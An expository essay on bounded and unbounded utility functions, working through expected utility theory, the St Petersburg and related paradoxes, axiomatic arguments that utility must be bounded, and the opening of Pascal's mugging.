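# Bounded utility functions and low-probability outcomes with very large payoffs

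## Expected utility and what it means for a utility function to be bounded

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An agent who follows it assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. The agent's utility function is the rule that assigns utilities to outcomes, and it is bounded when all the utilities lie between two fixed finite limits. Whether such limits exist makes no difference to most everyday choices, but it matters a great deal when an option carries a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. Without a limit, a large enough payoff can outweigh everything else the agent cares about, however unlikely it is.

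Some vocabulary first. An outcome is what finally happens. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each; "gamble" and "lottery" are other words for the same thing. A payoff is the amount of some good (years of life, money, people saved) that an outcome contains relative to a fixed baseline. This is how Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use the word, and they allow payoffs to be negative and, in principle, as large as one likes. If p(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X, and u(o) is its utility, then the expected utility of X is

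EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it keeps the walker dry but encumbered whether or not it rains. This outcome has utility 5, so the expected utility of taking the umbrella is also 5. Leaving it at home means getting wet if it rains (utility 0) and walking dry and unencumbered if it does not (utility 10). The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

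If the numbers are instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the three outcomes keep the same order. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. Evidently the numbers carry more information than a ranking does.

### Where the numbers come from

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic method for measuring how much better one outcome is than another. Frank Ramsey had suggested much the same method in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with three holiday destinations. Suppose you like Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. You compare a sure trip to Bangkok with a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and adjust the odds until you like both options equally. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4,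 Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

This procedure takes for granted that you value lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what your preferences must be like for that to be true. They must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, you find one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
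- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in your ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, when whatever fills up the remaining probability is the same in both.

If your preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value always ranks prospects in the same order you do. The converse also holds. The theorem does not require you to calculate expected utilities or to want utility itself. You want things like holidays, and the function describes how you trade them off under risk.

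All of the axioms are open to dispute. Many people feel that they would not accept any probability of death, however small, for $10, which goes against Continuity. Yet the same people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The economist Maurice Allais published a counterexample to Independence in 1953 that is harder to dismiss. A person chooses between two options before drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. The first option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the first. But if both options are changed to pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100, many of the same people choose the second. The change is the same for both options, so by Independence it should not affect the choice. Some theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake,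 and others that the axiom is too strong.

The theorem fixes the utility function only up to the choice of zero and unit. If you multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, the resulting function represents the same preferences. For example, if Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, then Bangkok has utility 4. A utility of a billion therefore means nothing by itself, but ratios of utility differences are meaningful. On either scale, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three quarters of the difference between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and that fraction is the chance of Cardiff at which you were indifferent between the gamble and Bangkok.

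This also explains why the two sets of numbers lead to different choices about the umbrella. In the first set, the utility of being dry and encumbered is halfway between the utility of being wet and that of being dry and free, so the walker should leave the umbrella behind only if the chance of dry weather is at least 1/2. In the second set, it is a third of the way, so the chance need only be 1/3. The actual chance is 0.4, so the walker should take the umbrella under the first set and leave it under the second.

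The same reading applies to very large utilities. If one payoff is a million times better than another, measured by utility gained over the baseline, that means the agent would give up the smaller payoff for any chance of the larger one that is better than one in a million.

### Ceilings and floors

A utility function is bounded above if no outcome's utility exceeds some number U, and bounded below if no outcome's utility is less than some number L. A function with both bounds is called bounded, and U − L is its utility range. Because the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, any bounded function can be rescaled to run between 0 and 1. A function with a bound of one and a function with a bound of a trillion may therefore describe the same agent. Agents with bounded utility functions differ instead in how fast their utility approaches the upper bound as payoffs grow.

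Boundedness is a stronger condition than every outcome having a finite utility. Every whole number is finite, for example, but the whole numbers have no upper limit. If there are only finitely many possible outcomes, as in the basic version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, one of them has the highest utility, so the function is bounded. If payoffs can grow without limit, the axioms still permit an unbounded function as long as each prospect has only finitely many possible outcomes. They rule it out once prospects can have infinitely many outcomes, as in the St Petersburg gamble, where the prizes double endlessly. This is why Kosonen (2022) can say, in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, that standard axiomatizations of expected utility theory imply a bounded utility function.

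A bounded function is also easily confused with one that merely flattens out. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further ducat is worth less to a person than the one before. It can therefore be sensible for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. A function with this property is concave, meaning that its graph rises less and less steeply. In expected utility theory, an agent is risk averse exactly when its utility function is concave. An agent with a concave function for lives saved would rather save 10 people for certain than toss a coin between saving 9 and saving 11.

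But a curve can rise ever less steeply and still pass every height. The logarithm does. Since log(2x) = log(x) + log(2), every doubling of the payoff adds the same amount of utility, and enough doublings will exceed any number you care to name. Compare two functions that do have a ceiling, for payoffs x of zero or more and some positive constant k:

u(x) = x/(x + k)  and  u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k).

Both start at 0 and approach 1 without reaching it. The first falls short of 1 by k/(x + k), and the second by e^(−x/k), which shrinks much faster as x grows. The constant k sets the scale, and in the first function it is the payoff that has utility 1/2. The table uses k = 10 and takes the natural logarithm of 1 + x so that a payoff of zero has utility zero.

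| Payoff x | log(1 + x) | x/(x + 10) | 1 − e^(−x/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 0.909 | 0.99995 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.990 | 1 minus about 10^(−44) |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.99999 | closer still |

A larger payoff is better in every column, so an agent with a bounded function still always prefers more. Bounded and unbounded functions differ in which gambles the agent will accept. Suppose the choice is between 9 extra years of life for certain and a 1% chance of some longer span y. The logarithmic agent takes the gamble if 0.01 × log(1 + y) is greater than log(10), which happens once 1 + y exceeds 10^100. That number is enormous but finite, and some finite payoff would also be enough for a one-in-a-million chance. For the agent with x/(x + 10), the sure 9 years have utility 9/19, or about 0.47, while a 1% chance of any y has an expected utility below 0.01,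 so no value of y is large enough. Diminishing marginal utility increases the payoff needed to justify a low-probability gamble, but only a bound can make the agent reject some gambles however large the payoff.

The payoffs so far have all been gains. Losses need separate treatment because a utility function can have an upper bound without a lower one. For example, if x can be negative, 1 − e^(−x/k) has no lower bound. With k = 10, a loss of 100 has a utility of about −22,000. The function x/(|x| + k) is bounded on both sides, between −1 and 1. An increasing function that is concave over all losses has no lower bound, so a function with a lower bound must be convex over some range of losses, where the agent is risk-seeking. With x/(|x| + k) and k = 10, the agent would choose an even chance of 200 years of suffering (and otherwise none) over 100 years for certain. Beckstead and Thomas point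 out that, in general, a lower bound requires rather extreme risk-seeking about very bad payoffs, and they doubt that further years of bad life become any less bad as they accumulate.

### Payoff, goodness and utility

A utility function can be bounded even if there is no limit to how good things can get. An upper limit might apply to any of three quantities.

When the outcome is saving lives, the payoff is the number of people saved. If only so many people could ever exist, the payoff is bounded, and any utility that depends only on that number also has a maximum, though perhaps an astronomically high one. A second quantity is how good the outcome is. On the most natural reading of utilitarianism, helping n people by a given amount is n times as good as helping one, so goodness is unbounded unless the number of people is bounded. Someone who discounts the value of future lives exponentially,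 as economists often do, might think goodness is bounded even if the number of people is not. The third quantity is the utility used to rank gambles, which could be bounded even if goodness is not. An agent might hold that saving two billion people is exactly twice as good as saving one billion, yet prefer saving one billion for certain to a 51% chance of saving two billion. Beckstead and Thomas call this "pure" risk aversion, meaning aversion to risk in value itself and not just in numbers of lives or years.

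Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, also distinguishes ideas about how good things are from ideas about how to weigh risks, but adds that the two are not always easy to separate. Separating them requires a scale that measures how much better one outcome is than another without referring to gambles, which only some theories supply. In the holiday example, the only evidence that Bangkok stood three quarters of the way up was a preference about a lottery. If that preference is all "three quarters" means, there is no separate scale of goodness that utility could differ from, and a bound on utility is the same thing as a bound on goodness.

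Classical utilitarians such as Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but most decision theorists now use it for a measure of preference. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that the word is ambiguous in economics, and that using it to mean how good something is for a person has led to mistakes since the middle of the twentieth century. Here it means only the number that goes into the expected utility formula.

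On at least one rival theory, a bound on utility cannot be explained by caution. Expected utility theory uses one utility function to represent both how good outcomes are and the agent's attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak separates the two, using a utility function u to measure how good outcomes are and a risk function r to adjust the probabilities. A chance p of a payoff y, with nothing otherwise, is then worth r(p) · u(y). However cautious the agent is, r(p) is positive, so the product still grows without limit if u does. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that in Buchak's theory a bound on u is more naturally a claim about value than about attitudes to risk. Whether bounding utility is a claim about value or about risk therefore depends on which theory of risk is right.

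### Decision trees

Most real choices unfold in steps, which a decision tree can show. At a choice node, the agent decides which branch to follow. At a chance node, chance determines the branch. Each path ends in an outcome with a utility. The umbrella tree begins with a choice node, and the branch for leaving the umbrella leads to a chance node with rain at 0.6 and dry weather at 0.4. If a walker caught in the rain has a 1/4 chance of finding shelter, the rain branch leads to a second chance node, and the path through rain to shelter has probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. To evaluate the tree, the agent works backward from the outcomes, taking the probability-weighted average of the branches at each chance node and the best available branch at each choice node. This method assumes that the agent's preferences will stay the same, which is not always true. Ulysses, for example, had himself tied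 to the mast because he foresaw that he would choose to stay with the sirens once he heard them.

### The question

*Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a donor who can either save one person for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves 10 people on average, and many donors would gladly take it. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 also saves 10 on average, as does a 10^(−26) chance of saving 10^27. An agent whose utility is the number of people saved prefers every one of these gambles to the sure rescue, even the last, where it lets someone die for a practically zero chance of saving anyone.

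An agent with the bounded utility function n/(n + 1,000) for n people saved stops accepting such gambles sooner. The certain rescue has a utility of about 0.0010, the 1% gamble about 0.0050 and the 0.1% gamble about 0.0009, so this agent accepts the first gamble and declines the second. If the constant is a million instead of a thousand, the agent starts declining at a probability of around one in a million. This lower threshold looks arbitrary, though it may also look like an improvement. With either constant, the agent eventually declines a gamble that would save ten times as many people on average as the certain rescue.

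## Gambles with infinite expected utility and the principles they break

A donor who counts every life equally will accept a very small chance of saving 10^27 people. That may be unwise, but the gamble has a finite expected utility, so the donor can compare it with other options. This comparison can fail when a gamble has infinitely many possible prizes. If utility is unbounded, some of these gambles have infinite expected utility, others have no defined expected utility, and seemingly indisputable principles of choice contradict one another.

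### The St Petersburg gamble

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. You win 2 ducats if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and in general 2^n on toss n. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so the expected payoff is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows past every number. An agent who wanted to maximize expected ducats would pay any price for a ticket. Yet half of all tickets win only 2 ducats, and one in 512 wins more than 1,000. Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the game in 1713, according to *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The name comes from the city whose academy published his cousin Daniel's analysis in 1738.

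Daniel Bernoulli thought any reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats. He explained this by diminishing marginal utility, and took the utility of wealth to be its logarithm. For a player who owns nothing else, the expected utility is then the sum of n × log(2)/2^n, which is 2 × log(2), or log(4), so the ticket is worth 4 ducats. Richer players should pay more, but not much more. With prizes in dollars, someone with $1,000 should pay up to $10.95, and a millionaire up to $20.88.

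Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had suggested two other answers in a letter to Nicolaus in 1728. In one, utility is the square root of the payoff, which makes the ticket worth about 5.8 ducats. In the other, utility rises in proportion to money up to 2^24 ducats (about 17 million) and then stays constant. Each of the first 24 prizes then adds 1 to the sum, and the 1/2^24 chance of a larger prize adds 1 more, so the ticket is worth 25 ducats. Cramer's own figure was 13 because his prizes started at 1 ducat, so the first 24 added a half each and the larger prizes again added 1.

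Doubling the cap adds only one ducat to the game's value. The same arithmetic applies to a casino with limited funds. If the casino held the world's output for 2020, about $84 trillion, the game would be worth about $46.

Logarithms and square roots solve the original game but not the general problem, as Karl Menger pointed out in 1934. If a utility function has no upper bound, then for every n there is a payoff with a utility of at least 2^n. If that payoff is the prize for heads on toss n, every term of the sum is at least 1 again. For the square root, prizes of 4, 16, 64 and so on are enough. For the logarithm to base 2, the prizes must be 2^(2^n), which gives 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than 4 billion. Only a function with an upper bound avoids this problem, because if no outcome has a utility above U, no probability-weighted average of utilities can exceed U.

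### Better than every prize

Assigning the ticket an infinite expected utility conflicts with two principles about when one prospect is better than another. Suppose the prizes are 2^n units of utility rather than money.

- Statewise dominance: if X turns out at least as well as Y in every case, and has a positive probability of turning out better, then X is better than Y.
- Prospect-outcome dominance: if X is better than every outcome that Y could yield, then X is better than Y.

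The name of the second principle comes from Beckstead and Thomas. The principle is appealing because if you would rather have X than anything Y might give you, you have no reason to choose Y.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, test these ideas on an agent called Lin, who values money linearly without limit. Suppose a version of the gamble pays nothing if heads has not come up within n tosses. It has n possible prizes, and each adds 1 to its expected value, so it is worth exactly n. The full gamble does at least as well in every case and better in some, so by statewise dominance it is worth more than n. Since this holds for every n, the full gamble is better than any finite amount, including every prize it can pay, and prospect-outcome dominance then implies that it is better than itself.

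Saying that the ticket has an infinite price does not avoid this problem. Suppose Lin owns something worth more to her than any finite sum, such as a priceless painting. Swapping it for the ticket is certain to leave her with something worse, so the painting is worth more than the ticket. Every sure thing is therefore worth either less than the ticket or more. Russell and Isaacs conclude that more exotic kinds of number cannot supply the missing value either, because the ticket would be certain to yield something worse than a sure outcome with that value.

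This leads Lin to make odd choices. She holds a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger in Long Beach offers to swap it for another, B, which depends on separate coin tosses, and to add $100. The ride there costs $50. The tickets are equally good in advance, so Lin goes. On the doorstep she learns that B has won $16. Ticket A is worth more to her than any finite sum, including the $116 she would get by swapping, so she refuses and goes home with A and $50 less. She would have refused whatever B had won, and she could have known this before she left.

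She can lose money even when she foresees the offer. In a variant, she knows that the stranger will tell her what A has won and then let her swap A and $100 for B, and that she would accept whatever A had won. Since she now regards B minus $100 as worse than A minus $50, she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, even though she could have attended, kept her ticket and paid nothing.

Lin violates the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. The principle applies to any division of the possibilities into a finite or infinite list of cases, each with positive probability. If X is at least as good as Y in every case, and better in at least one, then X is better than Y overall. Lin prefers B given any result for A, and A given any result for B, so to satisfy the principle she would have to prefer each ticket to the other.

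### The Petrograd gamble

The Petrograd gamble pays 2^n + 1 where the St Petersburg gamble pays 2^n. It pays one unit more in every state, so it is better by statewise dominance. But both gambles have infinite expected utility, so an agent who ranks prospects by expected utility, with infinity allowed as a value, must be indifferent between them.

A natural repair is to subtract the payoffs case by case before adding up. The difference is always 1, so its expected value is 1, and the Petrograd gamble comes out ahead. This works when both gambles depend on the same tosses in the same way. When they do not, a puzzle set out by Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, shows how little the repair achieves. (It is a version of the two-envelope paradox, which Barry Nalebuff presented in 1989.)

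Two St Petersburg gambles can use the same sequence of coin tosses. The first-toss gamble starts counting at toss 1, and the second-toss gamble starts at toss 2. Both offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they should be equally good. You might then learn how many tosses after the first it took to get heads, but not how the first toss landed.

| Further tosses until heads | Second-toss gamble pays | First-toss gamble pays, with equal chances | Average |
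|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 or 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 or 16 | 9 |
| n | 2^n | 2 or 2^(n+1) | 2^n + 1 |

The averages equal the Petrograd payoffs. Whatever you learn, the first-toss gamble is better by one unit, so the Countable Sure-Thing Principle implies that it is better overall, yet the two gambles are also equally good. Subtracting case by case does not help, because the differences add up to plus infinity when the first toss is tails and minus infinity when it is heads.

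### The Pasadena game

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described a game in 2004 that has no expected utility, not even an infinite one. The coin again lands heads for the first time on toss n. If n is odd, you win 2^n/n units, and if n is even, you lose 2^n/n. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added in this order, the terms approach the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Now take one positive term followed by two negative ones:

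1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − …

Every term of the original sum still appears exactly once. Since 1 − 1/2 is 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 is 1/6, and so on, the rearranged series simplifies to 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is only half the original sum, about 0.347.

The terms can be ordered to produce any total. The positive terms alone sum to infinity, and the negative terms alone sum to minus infinity. To reach 100, you can add positive terms until the total passes 100, then negative terms until it falls below, and keep alternating. There are always enough terms left to cross 100 again, and because the individual terms shrink toward zero, the total converges to 100.

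A prospect is a set of outcomes with probabilities, and nothing in that description fixes the order in which to add the terms. One could insist on the order of the tosses, but a spinning wheel could give the same prizes with the same probabilities, and then there would be no first toss. The sum for the St Petersburg gamble is infinite in every order. In the Pasadena game, by contrast, an agent has no reason to accept one price over another, and expected utility theory does not rank the game even against a sure gain of zero.

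### Bets that are good one at a time

Vann McGee argued in 1999 that an agent with unbounded utility will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. *Bounded Utility Functions*, the third essay in the series *Uncommon Utilitarianism*, outlines the construction. The bets below have the same structure. They use a fair coin, and amounts are in units of utility. Each bet names two tosses and is called off unless the first heads comes on one of them.

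| Bet | You lose | You win | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if heads first comes on toss 1 | 3 if on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 if on toss 2 | 12 if on toss 3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 16 if on toss 3 | 48 if on toss 4 | 1 |
| n | 4^(n−1) if on toss n | 3 × 4^(n−1) if on toss n + 1 | 2^(n−3) |

Every bet has a positive expected gain, so the agent accepts each of them. Suppose the first heads comes on toss 3. Bet 2 wins 12, bet 3 loses 16, and the other bets are called off, for a net loss of 4. If the first heads comes on toss 1 or 2, the net loss is 1, and if it comes on toss 4, the net loss is 16. The agent avoids a loss only if the coin never lands heads, which has probability zero, and with a small fee for the first bet the agent loses in that case too.

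An agent who stops after any finite number of bets is in a better position, because the last bet's prize has no loss to cancel it. That prize is improbable but large enough to make the whole package favourable. Each further bet cancels the previous prize and replaces it with a larger and less probable one, so after infinitely many bets no prize remains. The stakes have to more than double each time, because each prize is half as probable as the loss in the same bet, so the sequence must end if utility is bounded.

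One objection to this argument is that nobody can make infinitely many bets. McGee conceded this, but thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on our having finitely many choices. A commenter on the essay compared the argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …. Pairing the terms from the start gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, while leaving the first term alone and pairing the rest gives −1 − 1 − 1 − …. This conflict doesn't show that there is a largest integer, which suggests that the argument doesn't show that utility is bounded either.

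Russell and Isaacs also give McGee's case less weight than Lin's. When every available strategy is worse than some other, an agent can hardly be blamed for choosing one that is worse than another. McGee's bets create this situation, because taking one more is always better until the agent has taken them all. Lin, however, had two tickets and a taxi fare, and staying at home was a good option.

### Deriving a bound from axioms

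These puzzles can be turned into proofs that a rational agent's utility function is bounded. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom they rely on is Continuity. A sure million units of utility is better than nothing but worse than a St Petersburg ticket, so by Continuity some positive chance q of getting the ticket must be worse than the million. But a chance q of the version that stops after n tosses is worth q × n, which exceeds a million for large enough n. The full ticket is at least as good as that version, so every positive chance of getting it is better than the million, which contradicts Continuity.

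A defender of unbounded utility can reply that Continuity should cover only prospects with finitely many outcomes. This is a small concession. Russell and Isaacs think that the closely related Archimedean axiom, which rules out infinite differences in value, is attractive mainly because it makes the mathematics easier.

Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms are harder to reject. Savage derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. His first six axioms yield expected utility theory for prospects with finitely many outcomes, and the seventh, P7, extends it to prospects with infinitely many. Under P7, a weak form of prospect-outcome dominance, a prospect X is at least as good as a prospect Y if X is at least as good as every outcome Y could yield, and X is no better than Y if X is no better than any of them. Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that the full set of axioms implies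 a bounded utility function.

Unbounded utility requires giving up P7, as a spoiled St Petersburg gamble shows. The spoiled gamble pays nothing if the first toss is heads and is otherwise unchanged. Cut off after n tosses, it is worth n − 1. The complete spoiled gamble is therefore better than any finite amount, including every prize of the ordinary gamble. By P7, it is at least as good as the ordinary gamble. But it must be worse, because it pays 2 units less in half of all cases and the same in the rest.

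Kenneth Arrow derived a bound on utility from a different axiom, monotone continuity. If X is better than Y, X should remain better when some fixed outcome replaces its own in a sufficiently improbable event. More precisely, for any sequence of events that shrinks to nothing, the preference must survive the replacement from some point in the sequence on. Let X be the ordinary ticket and Y the spoiled one, and replace X's prize with nothing whenever heads takes more than n tosses. The altered ticket is worth n and the spoiled ticket is worth more than n, so the preference reverses. This happens even when n is so large that the change has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of affecting the prize.

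Arrow's axiom also implies that probability is countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Some theorists reject countable additivity for independent reasons, such as that it rules out a lottery in which every whole number has the same chance of winning. They must reject Arrow's axiom too. Rejecting countable additivity does not remove the other paradoxes, however. The chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on already add up to 1, so countable additivity cannot fail for those outcomes, and the argument from P7 does not use it.

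The philosophical literature mostly assumes a good deal about preferences before it reaches a contradiction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how little would do. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, gives three results. For the first, take a baseline outcome x0 and a sequence x1, x2, x3 and so on, where x1 is better than x0 and each later outcome is more than twice as good as the one before. In other words, an even chance of x2 or the baseline is better than x1 for certain, and so on up the sequence. Consider the gamble

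G = 1/2 chance of x0, 1/4 of x1, 1/8 of x2, 1/16 of x3, …

Replacing each outcome in G with an even chance of the baseline, x0, or the next outcome in the sequence is always an improvement. After the replacements, x0 has half the total probability. The chance of x1 is half the old chance of x0, or 1/4, and the chance of x2 is half the old chance of x1, or 1/8. The improved gamble has the same outcomes and probabilities as G, so G is better than itself.

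The proof does not require a utility function or assume that preferences are complete or transitive. Besides the endless sequence of outcomes, it assumes only that nothing is better than itself and that improving every part of a mixture improves the mixture, even when there are infinitely many parts. Christiano calls the second assumption Dominance. Giving up completeness, a common response to gambles without an expected utility, therefore does not avoid the result. Anyone who accepts the endless sequence of outcomes has to give up Dominance for infinite mixtures.

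Christiano's second result needs only a weaker dominance principle, but it requires outcomes that are unboundedly bad as well as unboundedly good. Under this principle, a mixture of prospects that are all better than some outcome must itself be better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Consider a gamble whose outcomes alternate between better and worse than a baseline, starting with a better one. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each outcome is more than twice as important as the one before. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the bad outcome outweighs the good one in every pair, so every pair is worse than the baseline. If we instead leave the first outcome on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first outcome and every pair are better than the baseline. The principle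 therefore implies that the gamble is both better and worse than the baseline.

The third result replaces "more than twice" with "exactly twice" and uses an indifference principle, under which a mixture should be exactly as good as the baseline if every part of it is. Grouped the first way, this gamble is exactly as good as the baseline. Grouped the second way, it is better, because the first outcome is better than the baseline and the rest is exactly as good. To derive the contradiction, Christiano also assumes that preferences are transitive and that an even mixture of a better and a worse prospect lies strictly between the two. Christiano regards the indifference principle as even harder to give up than dominance.

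Russell and Isaacs prove that dominance over infinite mixtures requires Limitedness, a condition slightly weaker than having bounded real-valued utilities: there is no infinite sequence of prospects each at least twice as good as the last, relative to a fixed baseline. Suppose Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home, and prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. No real-valued utility function fits her preferences, yet they satisfy Limitedness. They can be represented with two bounded utilities, one for the aquarium and one for the park, with the second used only to break ties. Limitedness even allows infinitely many such levels of importance, as long as there is no infinite sequence of ever more important levels. It therefore allows infinite values, but it rules out an agent who would accept any odds, however poor, for a long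 enough finite life.

### What a defender of unbounded utility can give up

One can keep the dominance principles by denying that the troublesome gambles are possible. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote in 1965 that anyone offering the St Petersburg game is a liar, because nobody has an indefinitely large bank. Goodsell replies that an agent can face such a gamble without an honest banker, as long as the agent's probabilities for larger and larger outcomes fall too slowly to offset their utilities. The gamble could also use a dartboard instead of a coin. The board divides into infinitely many regions, each with some positive probability p of being hit, and a prospect that yields 1/p units for whichever region is hit has infinite expected utility.

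Whether anyone's actual uncertainty produces infinite expected utility is partly an empirical matter. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism* describes an agent who gains one unit of utility for every planet in the universe and gives a probability of 1/2^n to there being exactly n planets. The utility function is unbounded, but the agent's expected utility is 2. Some replies to Christiano propose more generally that an agent can mix finitely many prospects at a time, without assuming that every infinite mixture is also a prospect. Christiano doubts that this keeps the spirit of unbounded utility, and thinks that an agent who takes such utilities seriously should give some probability to facing a St Petersburg gamble. Whether expected utility is finite depends on how an agent assigns probabilities to very large worlds. Under at least one influential family of priors, the universal priors,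 these probabilities do not fall fast enough for expected utility to converge.

Another option is to accept the gambles and revise the axioms. *Utility need not be bounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, weakens Savage's axioms so that they also allow unbounded utilities. The new system admits gambles with infinite utility but gives them a lesser status, much as measure theory treats functions with an infinite integral.

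The most developed defence is Goodsell's, a version of which appeared in *Noûs* as *Decision theory unbound* (2024). It gives up the Countable Sure-Thing Principle and keeps almost everything else: transitivity, completeness, the ordinary Sure-Thing Principle for finitely many cases, and stochastic dominance. Under stochastic dominance, moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones always makes a prospect better, and prospects with the same probabilities for the same outcomes are equally good. Goodsell proves that these principles are consistent with unbounded utility. He also shows that giving up completeness instead would not have been enough, because the first-toss puzzle leads to a contradiction even if only prospects with finitely many outcomes have to be comparable.

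The consistency proof is built on a method of ranking gambles. For a given number t, the method replaces every utility above t with t and every utility below −t with −t, so that every gamble has a finite expected value. X ranks at least as high as Y if, as t grows, X's value is at least as high as Y's from some point on. The Petrograd gamble therefore ranks above the St Petersburg gamble, and the first-toss and second-toss gambles rank equally. The method leaves some pairs of gambles unranked. If the prizes are −2, +4, −8, +16 and so on, the value oscillates between −1/3 and −2/3 as t grows, so the gamble is worse than a sure zero but has no ranking against a sure −1/2. Goodsell fills such gaps with an ultrafilter, a device from set theory that guarantees a complete ranking exists but gives no way to write it down.

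The defence causes problems even for gambles that look harmless. Suppose a prospect pays n units with probability 1/2^n, for each positive integer n. Its expected utility is 2. But capping the prizes at any t brings the expected utility below 2, so in the ranking just described the prospect is worse than a guaranteed 2 units. Goodsell's axioms permit both this ranking and the expected utility ranking. Deciding in favour of expected utility would require adding up infinitely many contributions at once, which is the kind of reasoning Goodsell has given up. He therefore thinks we should not accept expected utility theory for prospects with infinitely many outcomes, even when the expected utility is finite.

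Rejecting the Countable Sure-Thing Principle while keeping the rest of decision theory is also harder than this defence suggests. One reason to accept the ordinary, finite principle is that agents who violate it will sometimes pay to avoid information, or make choices they know they will regret. Lin does both, and Russell and Isaacs think neither objection depends on the number of cases being finite. Some philosophers answer that Lin before the trip and Lin on the doorstep are like two players in a game, each acting rationally and neither responsible for their joint loss. But this answer would also excuse someone who violates the finite principle, which Goodsell wants to keep. Goodsell argues that infinite cases have surprised us before, and that the failure of a tempting principle may be another surprise. Russell and Isaacs find the case for the countable principle strong, but they too think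 it reasonable to be suspicious of it, given what it implies about saving very large numbers of people.

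## Pascal's mugging: finite payoffs that grow faster than their probabilities shrink

The St Petersburg gamble has infinitely many prizes, and a defender of unbounded utility can hope that nobody ever faces one. But a single finite payoff can also cause trouble if it is large enough. In Pascal's mugging, someone promises or threatens a payoff so large that even a tiny probability of it outweighs a small certain loss. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that any chance of infinite happiness in heaven is enough reason to live as a believer. The mugging's payoffs are finite, but the same reasoning leads to a theorem about infinite sums. If an agent gives every computable hypothesis a nonzero probability and has unbounded utility, then under fairly weak conditions none of its options has a finite expected utility.

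### The threat and the promise

The original case comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number far too large to write out. The stranger is claiming that our world is a computer simulation and that he can use the much larger computer that runs it.

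The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promise and used much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a reward tomorrow. This Pascal values every happy day equally, without limit, and has no aversion to risk. His wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep whatever promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^(−16). The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, or 10^18. The expected gain is

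10^(−16) × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continued the story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they consider how far this will help him avoid future muggings.

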